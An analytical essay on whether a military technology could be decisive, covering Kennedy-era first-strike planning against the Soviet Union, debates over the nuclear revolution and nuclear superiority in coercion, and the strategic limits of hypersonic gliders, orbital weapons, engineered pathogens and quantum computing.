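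Major William Smith summarised the proposal for the president's military adviser in a memorandum also titled *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961). Kaysen assumed 88 aim points: 46 bomber bases, 26 forward airfields that the bombers would use on the way to America, and 16 points at missile sites. Strikes on the forward airfields could wait an hour, which left 62 points to hit at once. Twenty-one American bombers could each hit two neighbouring targets and another 20 could hit one each, so 41 would be enough, or 55 if a quarter dropped out on the way. The American bombers would fly in low, where Soviet radar was weak, and drop all their bombs within 15 minutes. Kaysen thought Soviet deaths would probably not be much more than 500,000.

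This may be the most realistic plan ever made public for a disarming first strike on a nuclear power. Kaysen thought it had a fair chance of substantial success, but he would not put a number on it. Some Soviet weapons might escape however skilfully the crews flew, because there could be more missile sites than he assumed, some bombers could be in the air, and missile submarines could be at sea. A few megatons on American cities could then kill between 5 and 13 million people, since a handful of large bombs could destroy New York and Chicago. Kaysen hoped to prevent this by sparing Soviet cities and holding back most of the American force as a threat. This relied on Soviet leaders responding calmly in the first hour of a nuclear war, and he admitted that whether they would was speculation.

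The first wave also did not target the shorter-range missiles aimed at Western Europe. *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer*, sent in September by Kennedy's military adviser, passed on Kennedy's question about whether adding those missiles would make the attack too big to come as a surprise. Kennedy also worried about whether he could control the war once it started.

Kennedy met General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, the next day. According to the surviving record, described in Burr's *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (2001), Power advised striking first if nuclear war became inevitable and the Americans had located the main Soviet nuclear targets. But he was unsure the Americans had found all the targets. He doubted the latest intelligence estimate, which put the Soviet Union's intercontinental missile launch pads at about 20, and wanted spy planes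 to fly over Soviet territory again to look for more.

Kennedy asked how quickly the Soviet missiles could fire. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told him a week later that it could take up to three hours in routine conditions, but only five to ten minutes if the crews were on alert and the missiles were fueled. That was a serious problem for Kaysen's plan. A 15-minute attack might catch missiles on routine standby in peacetime, when the United States had no reason to strike, but Kaysen meant it for use after heavy fighting in Germany, when the crews would surely be on alert.

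The Joint Chiefs never adopted the proposal. Khrushchev withdrew his deadline on 17 October, and four days later Roswell Gilpatric, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, gave a speech advertising American nuclear superiority. The Western powers kept West Berlin, but the wall East Germany had built through the city in August also stayed, because Kennedy was not willing to fight over it.

### How much retaliation would have survived

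On 20 July 1961, Kennedy received a briefing that described a Soviet surprise attack in late 1963 that would kill between 48 and 71 million Americans. Some writers believe that the Pentagon planned its own surprise attack for that date. The American Prospect (1994) drew that conclusion from a colonel's note of the briefing, which mentions a surprise attack in late 1963. The National Security Archive later obtained excerpts from the briefing itself, which show that the attack was Soviet. According to the note, Kennedy and his advisers did discuss an American pre-emptive strike. Kennedy asked about its effects, and Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, told him that an attack in the winter of 1962 would be much less effective because there would be fewer missiles.

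Two years later the government had a direct estimate of what striking first would achieve. The Net Evaluation Subcommittee's *Oral Report* (1963) compares wars that each side begins in July 1964:

| Who strikes first | Soviet weapons reaching the US | Megatons | Americans killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 409 | 2,584 | 93 million |
| United States | 108 | 662 | 63 million |

A US first strike would have cut the number of Soviet weapons reaching the United States by almost three-quarters but American deaths by only about a third, because the surviving weapons would all have gone to cities, starting with the largest. An attacker therefore has to destroy nearly all of its enemy's weapons before its own population is much safer.

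The study's analysts assumed that both sides had been on high alert for days and that the American strike also aimed at Soviet industry. A surprise peacetime attack on nuclear forces alone might have done much better. But the analysts also favored the American side by assuming that American intelligence knew the location of at least 90% of Soviet intercontinental missile sites, and that Soviet commanders would wait for a nuclear explosion on their territory before firing. Kennedy concluded that the two countries had reached a nuclear stalemate, the condition on which later theories of mutual vulnerability rest.

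During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States had about 2,000 long-range and medium-range bombers and over 200 intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union had about 135 long-range bombers and a few unreliable intercontinental missiles. Despite this advantage, Kennedy resisted pressure to bomb the Soviet missiles in Cuba. The Soviet Union removed them in return for a promise not to invade the island and a private promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Nuclear superiority may have strengthened Kennedy's position, but so did American naval and air superiority around Cuba, and historians disagree about how much each contributed.

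### Whether the lead could have been decisive

The 1940s are weaker evidence than they seem that a nuclear monopoly is not decisive, because the monopoly that failed to move Stalin consisted of a few dozen bombs that took days to assemble. If the monopoly had lasted until mid-1953, as the CIA guessed it would, the United States would have had over 1,100 weapons by then, about seven times as many as in August 1949. If it had lasted until 1955, the American stockpile would have included hydrogen bombs and had nearly 700 times the explosive power of the 1949 stockpile. Soviet armies might still have entered Western Europe, but they could not have stayed there long with no factories, fuel or government behind them. Such an arsenal would probably have met every condition for a decisive weapon except purpose.

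Whether the nuclear lead was decisive by that standard would have depended on which government held it. Truman and Eisenhower did not want to rule over ruins. A more ruthless government might have been content to destroy its rival, and might not have let bomb production slacken after 1945 as the United States did. It might also have accepted the 5 to 13 million deaths at the low end of Kaysen's 1961 range, but it would have known no better than Kaysen whether losses would stay that low.

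The American lead never met all the conditions at once. The United States had too few nuclear weapons while the Soviet Union had none, and by the time it had thousands, the Soviet Union could kill millions of Americans. The best opportunity probably came between about 1951 and 1954, when the American stockpile grew from 438 weapons to 1,703. The Soviet stockpile was still relatively small, and Soviet bombers could reach American targets, but most could not have flown home. The United States spent most of that time fighting China and North Korea, neither of which had nuclear weapons, and in July 1953 it accepted an armistice that left the front close to where the war had begun. Eisenhower believed that his hints about using atomic bombs had helped bring about the armistice, but many historians give more weight to Stalin's death that March.

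## What nuclear deterrence shows about later weapons

Kennedy had concluded by 1963 that neither superpower could attack the other without being ruined in return. Scholars call the general form of this idea the nuclear revolution. A nuclear power can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, but it cannot reliably prevent a well-prepared enemy from doing the same, even by striking first. Between two such states, military superiority therefore no longer leads to victory. Each step of this argument has serious critics.

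### Destroying cities without winning the war

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling compared nuclear war with earlier wars. An army used to have to beat the enemy's army before it could do much harm to the enemy's people. In the First World War, the Germans could not reach most French civilians without breaking through the Allied lines. Bombing was meant to skip this stage in the Second World War, but in Europe conventional explosives could not do enough damage quickly enough to make a government give in. Nuclear weapons can, and a state can use them at the start of a war or while losing it, so winning the fighting no longer protects a country from such damage.

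Schelling thought nuclear weapons made killing on this scale fast and made it available to the losing side. The ability itself was older, he argued, because by August 1945 the United States could have exterminated the defenceless Japanese without nuclear weapons, given enough time and persistence. Twenty years before Schelling, the strategist Bernard Brodie (1946) observed in *Implications for Military Policy* that TNT and incendiaries could destroy a city as effectively as the atomic bomb, but that the bomb would concentrate the violence into days. He concluded that armed forces, which had existed mainly to win wars, would now have to exist mainly to avert them.

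In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), the political scientist Robert Jervis counted a country as having won a war if fighting left it better off than making the concessions needed to avoid the war would have. Britain won the Second World War by this standard, even though the war left it poorer, because the alternative was Nazi domination. Jervis thought that nobody could win an all-out nuclear war in this sense, so he saw "mutual kill", rather than overkill, as the important fact about nuclear weapons.

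John Mueller, another political scientist, argued that nuclear weapons were essentially irrelevant to the long peace after 1945, because the prospect of another war like World War II was frightening enough to deter the great powers. He compared conventional and nuclear war to jumping from a fifth-floor and a fiftieth-floor window, since hardly anyone content with life would do either. Jervis replied that governments can hope to profit from a conventional war. Germany in 1940 and Israel in 1967 won quickly, and Soviet leaders may have thought the power they gained by 1945 was worth even their enormous losses. If a conventional war is slow, a government can also negotiate before the damage becomes unbearable.

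Jervis's argument is stronger than Mueller's, but nobody can test it by rerunning the Cold War without nuclear weapons. If Mueller is even partly right, some of the peace that people credit to nuclear deterrence had other causes, and the record is weaker evidence of how strong deterrence is.

### Whether an attacker can prevent retaliation

The founders of the theory made clear that deterrence depends mainly on the attacker's fear of retaliation. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer had called the atomic bomb a weapon for aggressors. Brodie answered that this was true only if the aggressor had no need to fear retaliation. A good chance of retaliation, or the attacker's belief in one, would be enough to deter. But he warned that a bomb its owner could use without such fear would encourage aggression, so he thought the first task of American policy was to guarantee that the country could strike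 back.

Schelling made the same point with two gunfighters in a Western town. Each can certainly kill the other, but the faster one may shoot first and survive. Likewise, if nuclear weapons could destroy each other on the ground, their efficiency would make them ideal for starting a war.

Many people in the 1950s overlooked this condition. They assumed that once both sides had the bomb, neither could attack without being destroyed in return. Albert Wohlstetter, who had studied how a surprise attack might destroy American bombers at their bases, disputed this in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). He argued that deterrence had stringent requirements and that owning nuclear weapons did not automatically meet them.

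Fearon's 2025 restatement of the theory, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, still applies only to states that have invested in a secure second strike. He holds that no reliable defence or means of pre-emption exists against such a state. A state that stops investing might lose that protection. Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that no missile defence could stop, is one such investment. Russia appears to have developed it partly because the United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences.

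The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that such investments are getting harder to rely on, because weapons are becoming more accurate and sensors better at finding targets. They estimate, as quoted in The Diplomat, that an American land-based missile had about a 54% chance of destroying a silo in 1985 and more than 74% in 2017. The figure for submarine-launched missiles rose from 9% to 80%. If an attacker aimed two submarine warheads at each of 100 silos, and each warhead succeeded or failed independently, about 83 silos would have survived in 1985 but only four in 2017.

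That change is big enough that silos alone are no longer a good basis for an arsenal. But four surviving missiles could still destroy several cities, and accuracy does not help against a submarine or truck that the attacker cannot find. The article in The Diplomat, which defends the nuclear revolution, argues that a perfect strike depends on an improbable best case and that an alliance between Russia, China and North Korea would greatly increase the number of targets. The number of targets can also grow without an alliance. Lieber and Press wrote in 2006 that the United States was close to being able to disarm Russia or China. China then had roughly 200 warheads, and it now has about three times as many.

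Brendan Green and Austin Long object on historical grounds that the superpowers kept trying to escape mutual vulnerability during the Cold War, and that Soviet leaders doubted their own arsenal would remain secure. Green's book *The Revolution that Failed*, which opens with *The Nuclear Revolution Revisited* (2020), follows American efforts to gain a nuclear advantage under Nixon, Ford and Carter. Green thinks the nuclear balance was more delicate than the theory allows. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* (Suh, 2022) places this work among studies, including those of Lieber and Press, which hold that states benefit from winning a nuclear competition.

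Governments' behaviour fits the theory poorly. In a *Book Review Roundtable* introduced by Francis Gavin, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald revisits Jervis's 1989 book *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution*. She writes that if the theory were a good guide to behaviour, nuclear states would keep small arsenals and modest conventional forces, and would not bother with missile defence. Instead, Nixon believed in nuclear superiority, Reagan tried to build a missile shield, and George W. Bush left the treaty that limited such shields. Jervis's explanation was that leaders kept applying ideas from before 1945 that no longer made sense.

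Jervis may be right about some leaders, but his explanation is a little too convenient, since it fits the theory to almost any behaviour. Governments also had secret intelligence about their rivals' weaknesses that most scholars lacked. Still, governments that tried to escape vulnerability did not necessarily succeed, and no American president was ever confident enough in a disarming strike to order one. Green and Long's work is better evidence that maintaining second-strike capability takes constant effort than that either superpower had lost it.

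### How much a first strike would have to gain

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a simple formula for how valuable a successful first strike would have to be before it was worth attempting. Let p be the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, V the value of success, D the cost of retaliation if the strike fails, and I the cost of the attempt. On average, striking is worth pV − (1 − p)D − I. Waiting is worth zero, because Tan assumes that a government that waits is safe. The two choices are equally good when V equals

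V* = (I + (1 − p)D) / p

A government that cares only about the average outcome should strike only if the prize is worth more than V*. The table uses D = 100 and I = 1.

| Chance of success (p) | Value the prize must exceed (V*) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 910 |
| 0.5 | 102 |
| 0.9 | 12 |
| 0.99 | 2 |

At even odds of success, the prize has to be worth slightly more than the harm that retaliation would do. Few prizes can be worth that much if retaliation means losing most of one's cities. At 99%, the prize need be worth only a fiftieth of that harm. A technology that raised the chance of success from 90% to 99% would cut the required value of the prize by a factor of six.

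A government also has to know which row of the table applies to it. Suppose its advisers think the chance of success is either 99% or 50%, and cannot tell which. The average is 74.5%, which raises the threshold from 2 to about 36. An attacker therefore gains little from an excellent plan unless it knows how good the plan is.

The formula treats a strike as either a complete success or a complete failure, though in practice some weapons would probably survive. This simplification is less misleading than it looks, because the harm from retaliation stays high until very few weapons are left, as the Net Evaluation Subcommittee's 1963 study suggested.

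The assumption that waiting is safe is much more important. Suppose a government believes there is a probability q that the enemy will attack if it waits, and that such an attack would also cost D. Waiting is then worth −qD, and the threshold becomes

V* = (I + (1 − p − q)D) / p

If a strike has a 50% chance of success, a 30% chance of being attacked lowers the threshold from 102 to 42, and a 50% chance of being attacked lowers it to 2. Above 51% the threshold is negative, so the government would strike even if its only gain were avoiding an enemy attack. It would be even more willing to strike if it expected, as the subcommittee did in 1963, that an enemy striking first would do more damage than one retaliating with forces that had already been hit.

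Jervis also argues, without the algebra, that starting a war can be rational for a state that expects to end up worse off, if not fighting looks even worse. When one side becomes better at destroying the other's weapons, the other has more reason to expect an attack and so more reason to attack first, which can in turn make the first side more afraid. Fearon thinks a leader is unlikely to calmly launch a first strike just because the odds have improved. He worries more about these reciprocal fears in an intense crisis or the opening days of a war.

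Tan uses the nuclear case mainly as a contrast with a race to build AGI. If an AI that its makers could not control would ruin both rivals whichever of them built it, a government that holds back faces the same risk of ruin as one that goes ahead. In the formula, q then equals 1 − p and D disappears, leaving a threshold of I / p, so the size of the catastrophe no longer deters anyone. This result assumes that holding back does not reduce the risk, which is doubtful if a rival would slow down in response. It still shows that the enormous destruction of a nuclear war deters governments only while they believe they can avoid the war by not starting it.

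### North Korea and the auction in risk

Fearon's main example of the theory's conclusion is North Korea. Its population is less than half of South Korea's, 7% of the United States' and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. Before 1945 such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Fearon thinks that North Korea's nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion, even without an ally. The United States has thousands more warheads, but this has not enabled it to overthrow the Kim family or make them give up their nuclear programme.

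North Korea is a less clear example than Fearon suggests. When it first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, its government had survived for 53 years after the Korean War. It had an alliance with China and thousands of artillery pieces, many within range of Seoul. Fearon mentions in a footnote that Seoul is dangerously exposed to conventional attack. Even before North Korea had nuclear weapons to deter an invasion, American pressure had failed to stop its programme. So North Korea shows that a poor country with nuclear weapons can be safe from much stronger countries, but it is weaker evidence that the weapons are the reason.

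Fearon argues that war between nuclear powers is still possible, but that a serious conflict between them would be more like an auction than a wrestling match. In a conventional war, as in wrestling, the bigger and more skilful side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. Nuclear powers bid against each other by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war or by using a few nuclear weapons, and a side that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid. The outcome therefore depends at least as much on how much each side cares as on how strong it is. For example, Kim Jong Un probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him.

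Schelling proposed bidding of this kind during the Berlin crisis of 1961. In a paper that Kennedy read that July, he advised that if the United States used nuclear weapons, it should choose targets to send a message to Soviet leaders, not for their military value. Gavin points out that Soviet commanders might have mistaken the message for the start of a general attack and fired everything they had. Because such bidding can accidentally destroy both sides, it is a bad way for even the stronger side to get what it wants.

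Nuclear weapons do not protect everything their owner holds. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their common border in 1969. Syria had no nuclear weapons and Israel probably did, yet Syria nearly pushed Israel off the Golan Heights in 1973. Some of the scholars Tannenwald cites say Pakistan grew bolder in Kashmir after its 1998 nuclear tests, though others note that it has gained nothing there. Of these attacks, only Syria's might have threatened to conquer a nuclear power outright, and the theory's strongest claim is that nuclear weapons deter conquest.

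### Whether nuclear superiority helps coercion

A state that cannot conquer a nuclear rival might still use a larger arsenal to frighten it into concessions. Matthew Kroenig has long disagreed with Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann about whether this works.

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, also treats a crisis as a contest in taking risks. He argues that the state with more nuclear weapons can take greater risks because it would suffer less in a nuclear war. His data cover 52 "crisis dyads", each pairing one nuclear-armed state with another in a particular crisis. In a later version of the analysis, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes* (2018), he reports that the superior state was more than ten times as likely as the inferior one to achieve its basic goals.

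Sechser and Fuhrmann instead study explicit compellent threats, which demand that another state change what it is doing or give something up, whereas deterrent threats tell it not to act. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2013) and *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book, both use a collection of 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. Some threats came from several states at once, so there are 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of these pairs. A threat counted as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

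| | Nuclear challenger | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Threats that succeeded | 20% | 32% (non-nuclear challengers) |
| Threats that succeeded when only the challenger had nuclear weapons | 16% | 33% (all other pairs) |
| Predicted success with other factors held equal | 29% | 41% (non-nuclear challengers) |
| Challengers that made a show of force | 78% | 74% (non-nuclear challengers) |

The finding is that nuclear weapons do not help. The 12-point gap in predicted success is not statistically significant, so it does not show that they hurt. Accounting for the size of each arsenal or using looser definitions of success did not change this. The last row shows that nuclear states were hardly more willing than others to take risks, which is a problem for Kroenig's explanation.

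Sechser and Fuhrmann also object to the data behind studies like Kroenig's, which come from a general catalogue of international crises. About 85% of its entries contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers in American aircraft rescued hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union complained. The catalogue records this as a victory for the United States and a defeat for the Soviet Union, although neither had threatened the other. In a post on the blog The Duck of Minerva, Kroenig (2013) defended his findings against their criticisms.

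*Survivability Not Superiority* (Higgins et al.), a separate and more damaging reanalysis, found Kroenig's result "extremely unrobust" because it disappeared under other reasonable ways of coding the cases and modelling the data. The reanalysis's own results suggest that the advantage that matters in a crisis is an assured second strike, not a larger arsenal. This fragility is unsurprising, since there are only 52 observations, several of them from the same crises.

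But Sechser and Fuhrmann's study is also limited, because most of its nuclear challengers were threatening states without nuclear weapons. Of the roughly 40 failed threats it lists, only four had a nuclear-armed target (three Soviet demands on China and one Indian demand on Pakistan). Its evidence is therefore mostly about whether a state can coerce others when it has no nuclear retaliation to fear, while Kroenig's is about crises between nuclear powers, so both could be partly right.

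They found that a state whose target could not retaliate with nuclear weapons still got its way by threats only 16% of the time, which bears directly on what a decisive weapon would be worth. The stakes were often too small to make nuclear use believable. Iran, for example, had no reason to think that the United States would destroy Tehran over the hostages at its embassy. But challengers sometimes imposed their will by force after a threat failed. A coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait after it ignored the demand to leave, and American troops removed Manuel Noriega after Panama ignored the demand to do so. Conventional forces achieved both results, which suggests that escaping retaliation is most useful to a state that can also win on the ground.

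All these statistics have a deeper problem, because governments choose which crises to enter and when to leave them, as *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) points out. A weak state that expects to lose may give in before anyone makes a public threat, so a real advantage might not appear in the data. Sechser and Fuhrmann tested for this and found that nuclear states were less likely than others to make demands over territory or leadership (51% against 72%), so harder disputes do not explain nuclear states' failures. These tests are sensible, but no statistical model can fully account for concessions that nobody recorded.

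*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), by Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald, suggests that the results conflict because nuclear crises work in different ways, so a study's answer depends on which crises it includes. Even the Cuban missile crisis is hard to classify. It looks like a win for the side with nuclear superiority, but Jervis thought it looked more like a compromise as historians learned more about it. In *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, Ruiz and Preble (2026) rely on Kennedy's scepticism about superiority during that crisis. They argue that advocates of superiority confuse deterrence with compellence by expecting weapons built to prevent an attack to extract concessions too.

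The evidence leans towards Sechser and Fuhrmann but doesn't rule out some advantage for the superior side in a few crises. Even if Kroenig is right, the advantage he describes is modest compared with what a decisive weapon would give. The winners in his data got what they wanted in particular disputes, but none disarmed or conquered a nuclear rival.

### What a new weapon would have to overcome

The nuclear precedent suggests that a new way of hurting people would change little between states that can already destroy each other. Fearon accepts that AI may create more ways to harm a population without defeating its army, but nuclear weapons already make almost unlimited harm of this kind possible. To be decisive, a new technology would have to take away the rival's ability to retaliate.

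Mutual vulnerability between Washington and Moscow has lasted about 60 years, which is some evidence that it is difficult to escape. The two richest military powers of their time spent heavily on finding a way out, and neither found one it was willing to use. But this evidence comes from a single period, with one main rivalry and one set of technologies. If there had been a 2% chance each year of a breakthrough that ended mutual vulnerability, there would still have been about a 30% chance of going 60 years without one.

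The defenders also had time to respond. The improvement in missile accuracy that Lieber and Press describe took 32 years, during which Russia and China could build mobile missiles and quieter submarines. This history is much weaker evidence about what would happen if a rival gained a comparable advantage in two years, or in secret. In 1946, Brodie expected the American monopoly on atomic weapons to be short, and thought another would most likely arise if one country secretly broke a ban on them. He considered such a concealed monopoly one of the most disastrous situations imaginable for world peace.

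## Hypersonic, orbital, biological and quantum technologies

Hypersonic missiles, weapons in orbit, engineered pathogens and quantum computers would not individually stop a major nuclear power from retaliating, though they regularly appear on lists of technologies that could revolutionise war. Some of them would make retaliation harder to prevent.

### Hypersonic gliders

A hypersonic weapon steers through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound (Mach 5). The main long-range type is the boost-glide vehicle, or glider. A large rocket, much like those that launch ballistic missiles, carries it to the edge of space. It then falls back into the upper atmosphere, levels out at a height of about 50 km and glides to its target.

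Warheads on intercontinental ballistic missiles have flown faster than Mach 20 for more than sixty years, so the speed of a hypersonic glider is not new. The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says the key difference is that a glider can change course after leaving its rocket. The defender therefore cannot easily predict where the glider will land or where to send an interceptor.

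*Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021) compares a glider with a ballistic warhead of the same weight on the same rocket. It uses lift and drag estimates from *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons* (Acton, 2015), which derived them from American test flights. Drag slows a glider throughout its flight, and one that begins gliding at 6 km per second loses half its speed over the next 6,000 km. A ballistic missile avoids most of this drag by flying above the atmosphere, either on a high arc that uses the least energy or on a lower, flatter path called a depressed trajectory.

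| | Ballistic missile, high arc | Ballistic missile, depressed trajectory | Glider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to an intercontinental target | Longest | Shortest | In between |
| Steering after launch | None, or only near the end | None, or only near the end | Throughout the glide |
| Visible to infrared satellites | During launch | During launch | During launch and most of the glide |
| Visible to ground radar | Early | Later | Only in the last few hundred kilometres |

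Satellites can easily see gliders because friction with the air makes them extremely hot. Tracy and Wright calculate that a type of American satellite dating from the 1970s could detect a glider for the first 19 minutes of its glide, and that newer satellites could follow it almost to the end. By the time it became too dim for the newer satellites to detect, it would be moving so slowly that it could travel only another 400 km forward or 200 km to the side.

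The best argument for gliders as first-strike weapons is that they would delay the radar confirmation that Russia and the United States want before they retaliate. A glider 400 km away and moving at 3 km per second would arrive in just over two minutes, leaving too little time for radar to help. A few gliders aimed at command centres might cause dangerous confusion. But either country could decide in a crisis to rely on its satellites alone.

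Gliders still fail the condition on retaliation, because they do not help locate submarines or mobile launchers. They also require more missiles. The missile that carries Russia's nuclear glider, Avangard, can carry six ordinary nuclear warheads but reportedly only one glider. To aim one weapon at each of the 400 American silos, Russia would need 400 of these missiles if they carried gliders, but only 67 if they carried ordinary warheads.

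Dodging defences is more useful to a country that is retaliating. The Congressional Research Service reports that Russia sees Avangard as a way through American missile defences after an attack, and that China may want nuclear gliders for the same reason. A glider flies too low for the long-range American interceptors, which cannot hit anything below about 100 km. Wright and Tracy (2023), in *Hypersonic Weapons*, find that escaping the best short-range defences is harder and requires a glider to stay well above Mach 5 throughout its glide. They argue that a ballistic missile whose warhead steers near the end of its flight would often do better, and cite a US Congressional Budget Office estimate that gliders could cost a third more.

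Gliders would become more dangerous if an attacker could track mobile launchers continuously, since a glider could change course towards a launcher that had moved. Non-nuclear gliders accurate enough to destroy silos would also let a government attack a nuclear arsenal without being the first to use nuclear weapons. But Klare (2023) warns in *Assessing the Dangers*, a report for the Arms Control Association, that a country under conventional hypersonic attack might think a nuclear strike was coming and launch its own weapons.

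### Hypersonic missiles in combat

Russia has used missiles that it calls hypersonic against Ukraine, but the two best known are not gliders. Kinzhal is a ballistic missile launched from an aircraft. Russia describes Zircon as a hypersonic cruise missile with a top speed of Mach 9. Ukrainian military intelligence disputes this, saying that Zircon flies much like a ballistic missile, has reached only Mach 6.8 and carries a smaller warhead than one of Russia's cheap cruise missiles (Rushton, 2026, *Ukraine's military intelligence reveals capabilities of Russian Zircon missiles*). Ukraine has an interest in playing down the weapon, but it has also had plenty of wreckage to examine.

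Ukraine stopped few of these missiles in the autumn of 2026. It shot down 26 of an estimated 331 ballistic and hypersonic missiles between September and November, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). That count may be too low, because it includes eight interceptions in September, while the air force reported downing eight ballistic missiles and eight Zircons that month, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian Forces down some 4,700 aerial targets, over 48,000 drones in Sept* (2026). The higher figure would raise the share only to about 10%.

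A shortage of American Patriot interceptors explains much of this failure. On one night in February, Ukraine shot down both Zircons Russia fired but only four of 11 ballistic missiles, according to UNN's *374 out of 420 drones and 32 out of 39 Russian missiles* (2026). Two missiles are too few to show that Zircons are easier to hit than ballistic missiles, but they show that a defender with the right interceptors can stop a hypersonic missile.

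Israel had many more interceptors in its 2026 war with Iran. It stopped almost 90% of 650 medium-range ballistic missiles, according to Breaking Defense's *Six key takeaways about Iran's missiles, two months into the war* (2026), although the United States used more than half its stock of one important interceptor in the process. Iran says it used a true glider, the Fattah-2, in combat for the first time during that war. The Zambian Observer's *Iran Claims First Combat Use of Fattah-2 Hypersonic Missile* (2026) notes that independent confirmation is limited.

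In both wars, the supply of interceptors seems to have mattered more than whether a missile was hypersonic. Neither war tested an intercontinental glider or an attack on a nuclear arsenal. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, has kept fighting despite missiles it mostly cannot stop.

### Weapons in orbit

An orbital weapon would circle the Earth until its operators commanded it to slow down and fall on its target. It could carry a nuclear warhead or be a heavy metal rod that does damage by the speed of its impact alone.

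A weapon in orbit would not strike almost at once, because it is moving sideways at great speed and does not drop straight down. At a height of 500 km, a satellite travels at 7.6 km per second and circles the Earth every 95 minutes. If it brakes gently, it comes down on the other side of the world about 45 minutes later, whereas an intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes. Braking harder brings it down sooner but uses more fuel, which also has to be launched into orbit. From geostationary orbit, where satellites stay above one point on the equator, a gentle descent takes about five hours.

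A satellite also spends most of its time out of reach of any particular target. Grego notes in *The Physics of Space Security* that urgent tasks in general require a constellation of satellites. Suppose each weapon could hit anything within 3,000 km of a point ahead of it, which is generous. That circle covers about 5% of the Earth's surface, so if the satellites were spread evenly, about one in 18 could reach a given target at any moment. Keeping one weapon in reach of each of China's roughly 320 new silo launchers would take nearly 6,000 satellites. Choosing orbits that pass over China more often would reduce the number, but most of the fleet would still be out of reach at any moment.

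An attacker that chose the moment in advance could have many satellites arrive together. The rival would probably notice, because satellites follow predictable paths and, as Grego says, cannot hide. But the rival could track a satellite without knowing what it carries. A country with thousands of communications satellites might disguise weapons among them.

Metal rods dropped from orbit would be a poor substitute for nuclear warheads. Even if a ten-tonne rod hit the ground at full orbital speed, which air resistance would prevent, it would release the energy of only about 70 tonnes of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released the energy of about 15,000 tonnes. An analysis in the online publication Dauntless Space compares rods in low and geostationary orbits with weapons on Earth and finds that the rods have no advantage in cost, flight time or explosive power.

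Cost used to be a strong objection to all orbital weapons. A study published after China's 2007 anti-satellite test, and described in SpaceNews, found that weapons on Earth would be about as capable for most purposes and better value. Reusable rockets have weakened that objection, and SpaceX already operates more than 6,000 satellites. Orbital weapons therefore no longer clearly fail the condition on numbers, but they still fail the condition on retaliation because they cannot find submarines or mobile launchers. A 1967 treaty also bans nuclear weapons in orbit.

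The more immediate possibility is a fractional orbital bombardment system, a missile that briefly enters orbit and comes down before completing a circuit. China has reportedly tested one carrying a glider. The Congressional Research Service says such a weapon could approach the United States over the South Pole, avoiding sensors that cover the northern routes. Infrared satellites would still detect the launch.

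Orbital weapons would pose a greater threat if a country could hide thousands of nuclear warheads in orbit and bring them down within a few minutes. A short braking burn is much fainter than a missile launch, so the victim might have too little warning to fire its silo-based missiles. The attacker would still need another way to counter the victim's submarines.

### Engineered pathogens

An engineered pathogen is a microbe that people have altered, for example to make it more dangerous. The worst imaginable pathogen might kill as many people as a nuclear war, but that would not give the attacker control over the survivors or their weapons.

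Disease is also slow, with people falling ill days or weeks after infection, while a nuclear launch takes minutes. A government that discovered who had attacked it would therefore have ample time to retaliate. The attacker could not be confident of the result either, because nobody can rehearse an epidemic and a pathogen may change as it spreads. The disease could also reach the attacker's own people. Biological weapons therefore fail the conditions on retaliation, confidence and purpose.

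Biological weapons might be more useful as a deterrent of last resort. A government that feared losing its nuclear arsenal, or had never had one, might threaten to release a pathogen if a stronger country tried to destroy it. An attacker that had found every nuclear weapon would then still have to fear retaliation. The threat would be hard to believe, since the disease could kill the government's own citizens and people in neutral countries, but it would be more credible if the government was about to be overthrown anyway.

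A deterrent also works only if the enemy knows about it. The Soviet Union secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, and it could hardly deter anyone with weapons it denied having. A country that admitted to having them would reveal that it was breaking the treaty and might provoke the attack it feared.

Even a more selective pathogen would not be decisive, because the attacker would still need another way to disable the victim's nuclear weapons. A country that could do that would have little need for the pathogen.

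### Quantum computing

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of both states, and this lets it solve a few kinds of problem in far fewer steps. One such problem is finding the factors of very large numbers. Much of the internet's encryption relies on how hard this is for ordinary computers.

In *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, Kroenig (2021) lists decoding enemy communications among the potential military benefits of quantum computing. He quotes the International Institute for Strategic Studies, which had little doubt that quantum technologies would be disruptive once armed forces used them at scale.

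Quantum computers would need to be much larger to break modern encryption. Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, had 105 qubits. In May 2025 Craig Gidney, a Google researcher, estimated that a computer with slightly under a million qubits, nearly 10,000 times as many as Willow had, could break a widely used form of encryption in less than a week. His 2019 estimate was 20 million qubits. Better methods therefore cut the requirement by a factor of 20 in six years, and the gap may close sooner than growth in qubits alone would suggest.

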